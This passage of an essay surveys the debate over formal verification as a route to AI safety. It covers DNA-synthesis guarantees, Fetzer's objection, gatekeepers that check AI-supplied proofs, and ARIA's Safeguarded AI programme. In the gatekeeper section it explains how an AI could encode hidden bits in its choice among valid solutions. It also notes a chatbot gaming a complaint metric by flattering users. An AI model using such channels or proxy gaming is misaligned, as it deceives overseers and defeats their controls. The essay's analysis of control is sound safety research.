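Much of the dispute concerns machines that synthesise DNA, which someone could use to make a dangerous virus. Hatfield-Dodds says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proving a DNA sequence safe for humans would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro, in a comment on Ammann's reply, answers that he and Tegmark never proposed judging automatically which sequences are safe. He says a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the machine would provably make nothing else. That system is much more practical, but it is narrower than the proposal in their paper, where they also imagine design software that creates only what is "provably safe for humans".

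Ammann suggests a guarantee between these two. To show that a virus cannot infect a person, a program would check each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells, looking for any pair that could let the virus in. If there were 10 viral proteins and 3,000 human ones, the program would check 30,000 pairs and would not have to simulate a whole body.

| Guarantee | What the proof has to model | What it leaves open |
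|---|---|---|
| The machine makes only approved sequences | The machine's software and hardware | Whether the approved sequences are harmless |
| The sequence cannot help a virus enter human cells | How pairs of proteins interact | Toxins and diseases of crops or animals |
| The risk of any harmful use is below a limit | Biology, and what people may do with the product | Any use that nobody has thought of |

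The guarantee about approved sequences looks achievable because it concerns a machine that engineers design. The guarantee about cells is an over-approximation that, as Ammann acknowledges, would also reject some useful gene therapies. It also needs a reliable limit on errors in predicting how proteins interact. The guarantee about any harmful use is closest to one of the examples Dalrymple and colleagues list, and Hatfield-Dodds's objection fits it best.

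### Fetzer's abstract programs and physical machines

The philosopher James Fetzer made a more general form of the objection in *Program verification* (1988). He distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which cause physical changes in a computer. A proof can establish facts about an algorithm, but people know about physical machines only through observation, which never gives certainty. He concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

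Fetzer was objecting to a claim that the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare had actually made. Barwise's 1989 account of the dispute, *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, quotes Hoare as writing that, in principle, one can discover every consequence of running a program from its text by deduction alone. Fetzer was right that this is too strong, since one cannot tell from a program's text whether a chip will overheat.

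His critics replied that the gap is too small to matter. Engineers can describe a computer down to its logic gates, and a physical gate nearly always behaves like its mathematical counterpart. Barwise accuses verifiers of confusing a model with the thing it models, but notes that all applied mathematics has this gap and that models of computers are better than most. Paulson adds that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who wants to abandon testing. The developers of seL4 still test the system's speed, the code they assumed to be correct, and whether the system's functions do what users expect.

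This reply works for computers largely because manufacturers build them to fit the model and discard chips whose gates do not behave like logic gates. No one can similarly remove pedestrians who run faster than the 2 m/s a model assumes. Fetzer's argument applies equally to a chip and a street, but the evidence that the model fits is far better for the chip. Omohundro makes the related point that engineers in every field design systems so that simple models describe them. Proofs can therefore establish the most where people control the design, as in a fenced warehouse.

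Even chips can behave differently from their models. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties. Dickson asks how a buyer can know that a machine matches the one in the proof and has no manufacturing defect or hidden back door. Ammann suggests cryptographic identification and hardware that detects tampering. These would make it much harder to substitute a different machine, but the buyer would still have to trust whoever made and inspected the hardware.

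A more speculative objection is that theories of physics may change. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who suspects that a safety proof might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are accurate for the conditions in which computers operate, and that the specification can forbid a system from leaving those conditions. This answer is convincing, because Newton's laws still predict braking distances well despite later revisions to physics. A proof about a car is far more likely to fail because of ice on the road than because of a new physical theory.

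### Harm in a formula

Some harms are easy to define. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of requiring that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. Even this requirement is incomplete, because a thief with a stolen password satisfies it.

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a harder example, a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, so the world model would need an enormous amount of detail. People also disagree about what counts as harm. An engineer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, which would resemble the specifications for Fisher and Dennis's agents. But nobody can reliably read the beliefs of a large neural network.

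A measurable substitute, such as the number of complaints, can fail once a system optimises for it. For example, a chatbot might reduce complaints by flattering its users. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A capable system needs a more accurate specification than a weak one because it is better at finding ways to satisfy what people wrote without doing what they meant.

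Ammann answers that a specification can name conditions to avoid in one setting, such as an overloaded power line, without defining harm in general. It can also apply to a whole system when nobody can specify one of its parts. For example, one can require a car to keep its distance from pedestrians without a formula for identifying them in images. She considers the approach promising for power grids and supply chains but not for chatbots, because natural language is too open.

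Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates describe the approach as suited to closed, well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility, but as necessary for current or near-future AI when they discuss importance. He adds that different people often make these two claims. The objection is fair, because many people encounter AI mainly through language, and the false tip to the Philadelphia police shows how an ordinary web form can lead to harm that is hard to specify. Ammann can reply that verified software and power grids would leave a dangerous AI with fewer targets. That protection would be valuable, but it would not be a proof about the AI's own behaviour.

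### Checking the answer instead of the network

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that nobody can verify the networks in question. Even a small language model has a few billion parameters, while the largest network in the 2026 verification competition's results had 138 million. He adds that verifiers often treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact, which can make a proof irrelevant to the real network.

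Ammann and Omohundro largely agree, and propose verifying the network's output instead. The network must submit each solution with a proof that the solution meets the specification. A separate program, the gatekeeper, checks the proof and blocks the solution if the check fails. The gatekeeper can be simple because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a proof checker of only 300 lines. They would let an AI write the code and the proof, but not the checker, and would leave the specification to humans. The BMW's planner worked under a similar arrangement.

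An AI could still hide a message in a solution that satisfies the specification. If 1,024 solutions satisfy it, the AI's choice among them can carry 10 bits of information, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Ammann suggests that the AI should also have to prove that its solution is the only one. It can then only answer or decline, which conveys one bit. But most practical tasks, such as writing a program or driving through a town, have many acceptable solutions. For such tasks, she proposes a limit on how much information the choice may carry.

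Tegmark would go further and replace some networks with ordinary code. He and a colleague trained a network to add binary numbers, used an automatic tool to turn what it had learned into a short Python program, and proved that the program adds any two numbers correctly. The result is stronger than the one for the drones because the proof applies directly to the program. The proof was possible because addition has an exact definition. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit code can match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, such as recognising images.

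His main complaint is that a verified gatekeeper has not solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", because an engineer now has to convince people that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the time directly on what could go wrong and why. Omohundro replies that a complex system without a proof is very likely to be unsafe, and that capable AI will find every weakness.

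Both claims may be true. Moving the problem helps if the new problem is easier to inspect. For keeping a safe distance, the problem moves from the millions of weights in a network to four numbers about reaction time, acceleration and braking, which regulators can debate and engineers can measure. For the requirement "never mislead anyone", it moves from the network to a model of human society, which is no easier to inspect.

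### When proofs become cheap

The computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis raised a different objection to verification in 1979. As Barwise recounts, they argued that mathematicians trust a proof because other mathematicians read it and try to find mistakes, and that nobody would do this for proofs about programs, which are long and boring.

This objection no longer holds, because software can check tedious proofs and AI can now write them as well. In her reply to critics, Ammann cites an increase from 26% to 63% in a year on a set of mathematical exercises as a sign of rapid progress. Her 2026 plan also cites *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert and colleagues, 2025), which presents an AI system called AlphaProof. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a language whose checker tests every step.

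Proofs about software could benefit from the same abilities. Ammann's 2026 plan reports that AI agents write programs much faster than people can verify them. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line toolkit for biologists, a job that would have taken engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks, though this demonstrated an ability to write programs rather than to prove them correct. Language models have also written coordination protocols that a model checker accepted, although the agents did not always follow them.

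Harm can occur only if the proof is wrong, an assumption is false or the specification leaves out the harm. The union bound therefore gives

P(harm) ≤ P(wrong proof) + P(false assumption) + P(gap in the specification)

Suppose these three probabilities are 0.1%, 1% and 0.5%, for a total of 1.6%. A perfect proof removes only the 0.1%, leaving 1.5%. In the formula (M ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ A ⇒ (W ⊨ G), proofs that are easy to produce establish M ⊨ Ĝ more reliably, but they do not make A true.

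Easier proofs can still reduce the number of assumptions. The Safe-ROS robot relies on an operating system that its developers did not verify. If proofs took almost no effort, they could verify the operating system too, replacing an assumption with a theorem. Developers could also repeat a proof after every software update, which they cannot do with millions of driven miles. However, a limit on how fast pedestrians run would remain an assumption no matter how easy proofs became.

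AI might also improve the models and specifications themselves. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write world models as readable programs, criticise a proposed specification, or find cases where two specifications give different answers. For example, an AI might ask the person who defined the parking assistant's domain whether ice should count as snow. This seems useful because people often find it easier to recognise a missing case than to think of one.

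Dickson expects AI to help with proofs but much less with models, at least until it is so capable that the help comes too late. AI has advanced quickly since he wrote, but proofs are still easier to check than models. A 300-line program can confirm that a proof is correct even if its author is untrustworthy, whereas engineers can only check a model of a street by comparing it with observations. AI could speed up those comparisons and find recorded movements that the model does not allow, but it cannot find events that nobody has recorded. Ammann therefore wants people to review any model that an AI helps to write.

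If AI writes the proofs and machines check them, people have to trust only the specification and the assumptions. But the 1979 objection then applies to these, since they may also become long and boring, and no machine can confirm that they describe what people want.

### A British programme turns to software

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research for the British government, has put £59 million into these ideas. The original plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), aimed to challenge three sceptical claims: that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, that AI which provably met such a specification would not be competitive, and that nobody would use it. The programme was to end with an AI system running part of a power grid, a supply chain or something similar behind a gatekeeper, with numerical safety guarantees and better performance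 than existing methods.

ARIA has since changed much of the plan.

| Part of the programme | Plan in 2024 | Plan in 2026 | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | One large team adapts AI models to write world models and proofs | Cancelled, and £18 million moved to tools | General AI models are gaining these abilities anyway |
| Tools | A language and platform for models, specifications and proofs | A broader toolkit for large numbers of AI agents | AI can now make use of more powerful tools |
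| Applications | Physical systems such as power grids | Cybersecurity first, physical systems later | The need is most urgent there |
| Wider aim | International agreement to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers | A society that can better withstand attacks and accidents | Timely agreement has become less likely |

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says every leading AI model of the previous year was more capable than he had expected. He thought that probably none of the teams applying for the machine-learning money would be worth funding, because their work would soon be unnecessary. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

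On the *Safeguarded AI* website, ARIA gives a further reason for dropping the planned funding call for physical applications. The programme had hoped to show a safer way to deploy AI than giving everyone access to a general chatbot. It had assumed that developers might not make dangerous models openly available, and ARIA now considers that assumption false. Existing projects on physical systems, including one on drug supply chains, continue until their scheduled end. Ammann has succeeded Dalrymple as director.

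These reasons do not include difficulty in modelling the physical world, so the change does not show that the critics were right. But the funding has moved to the area where their objections are weakest. A firewall receives digital messages through a fixed interface, and its designers can account for every possible message without modelling the senders. The programme is due to end in 2027, and by then it may have produced strong evidence about verified software but left the more disputed claim, about safety in the physical world, largely untested.

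### Verify the decisions, test the whole

Sifakis and Harel (2023), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, take a position between the two sides. Joseph Sifakis co-invented model checking, and David Harel created a widely used notation for specifying how systems react to events. They argue that traditional engineering, which derives a system from a complete model, cannot handle the complexity of an autonomous car. A single large neural network that turns images into steering commands can handle it better, but nobody can explain or rigorously validate such a network.

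Sifakis and Harel recommend a hybrid in which neural networks recognise objects and software based on an explicit model decides what to do. Engineers can then prove that the software keeps the car at a safe distance as long as the networks are correct. Sifakis and Harel call this "relative verification" and consider it the best possible for a system with both kinds of component. They acknowledge that somebody has to define what "correct" means for a network, most likely in terms of probabilities. A perception contract is a more useful definition, because engineers can measure how often a network exceeds the permitted error.

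The hybrid involves a trade-off between trust and performance. A learned planner may drive more smoothly than a verified one, and a verified component that overrules it will sometimes brake unnecessarily. Sifakis and Harel accept this trade-off and expect components that check the car while it drives to replace much of the work engineers once did at the design stage.

Sifakis and Harel regard simulation and testing as the only realistic method for a whole traffic system. Each car may be safe by itself and still contribute to a failure. For example, if four cars reach a four-way stop together and each gives way to the car on its right, all four wait forever. Sifakis and Harel conclude that formal verification of such overall properties "is not feasible", partly because the general problem is undecidable when the number of agents can vary.

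This conclusion is too strong, because undecidability does not prevent proofs about particular systems. The cutoff for the robots on separate tracks covered teams of any size, and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules out collisions among any number of cars that obey it. The conclusion is more plausible for a city, where cars with different software mix with cyclists and pedestrians who follow no common rule.

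### Evidence that would settle more of the dispute

Hatfield-Dodds says he would love to see a demonstration project. A convincing one would control something physical, such as part of a power grid, for a year or more. Its developers would publish the world model, the specification and the promised failure rate beforehand, and skilled attackers would then try to break the system. If the system stayed within the promised failure rate and performed at least as well as an unverified one, critics would have to give up the claim that useful and sound models of the physical world cannot be built.

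Nobody could confirm a very low failure rate directly, because the test would take too long. Individual assumptions are easier to test because opportunities to check them arise more often. Hard braking tests a car's assumption about road grip, and a grid operator can compare predicted and actual demand every few minutes. If such assumptions failed as rarely as expected, even in unusual weather and after software updates, the case for world models would be much stronger.

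Other results should make advocates more cautious. One would be a series of accidents in which the proof was correct but an event outside the model caused the harm. Another would be gatekeepers that intervened so often that operators switched them off. AI-written specifications also need testing. For instance, experts could approve a specification, and a second team could then look for harms it permits. If the second team found as many gaps as in specifications written by people, making proofs easier to produce would mostly lead to guarantees about the wrong properties.

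The claim that proof is the only path would be in doubt if another method could predict how AI systems behave under attack. For example, researchers might learn to forecast a network's failures from its internal workings so well that skilled attackers could not find any the forecasts had missed. Proofs would still be useful, but Tegmark and Omohundro could no longer argue that nothing else offers comparable assurance.
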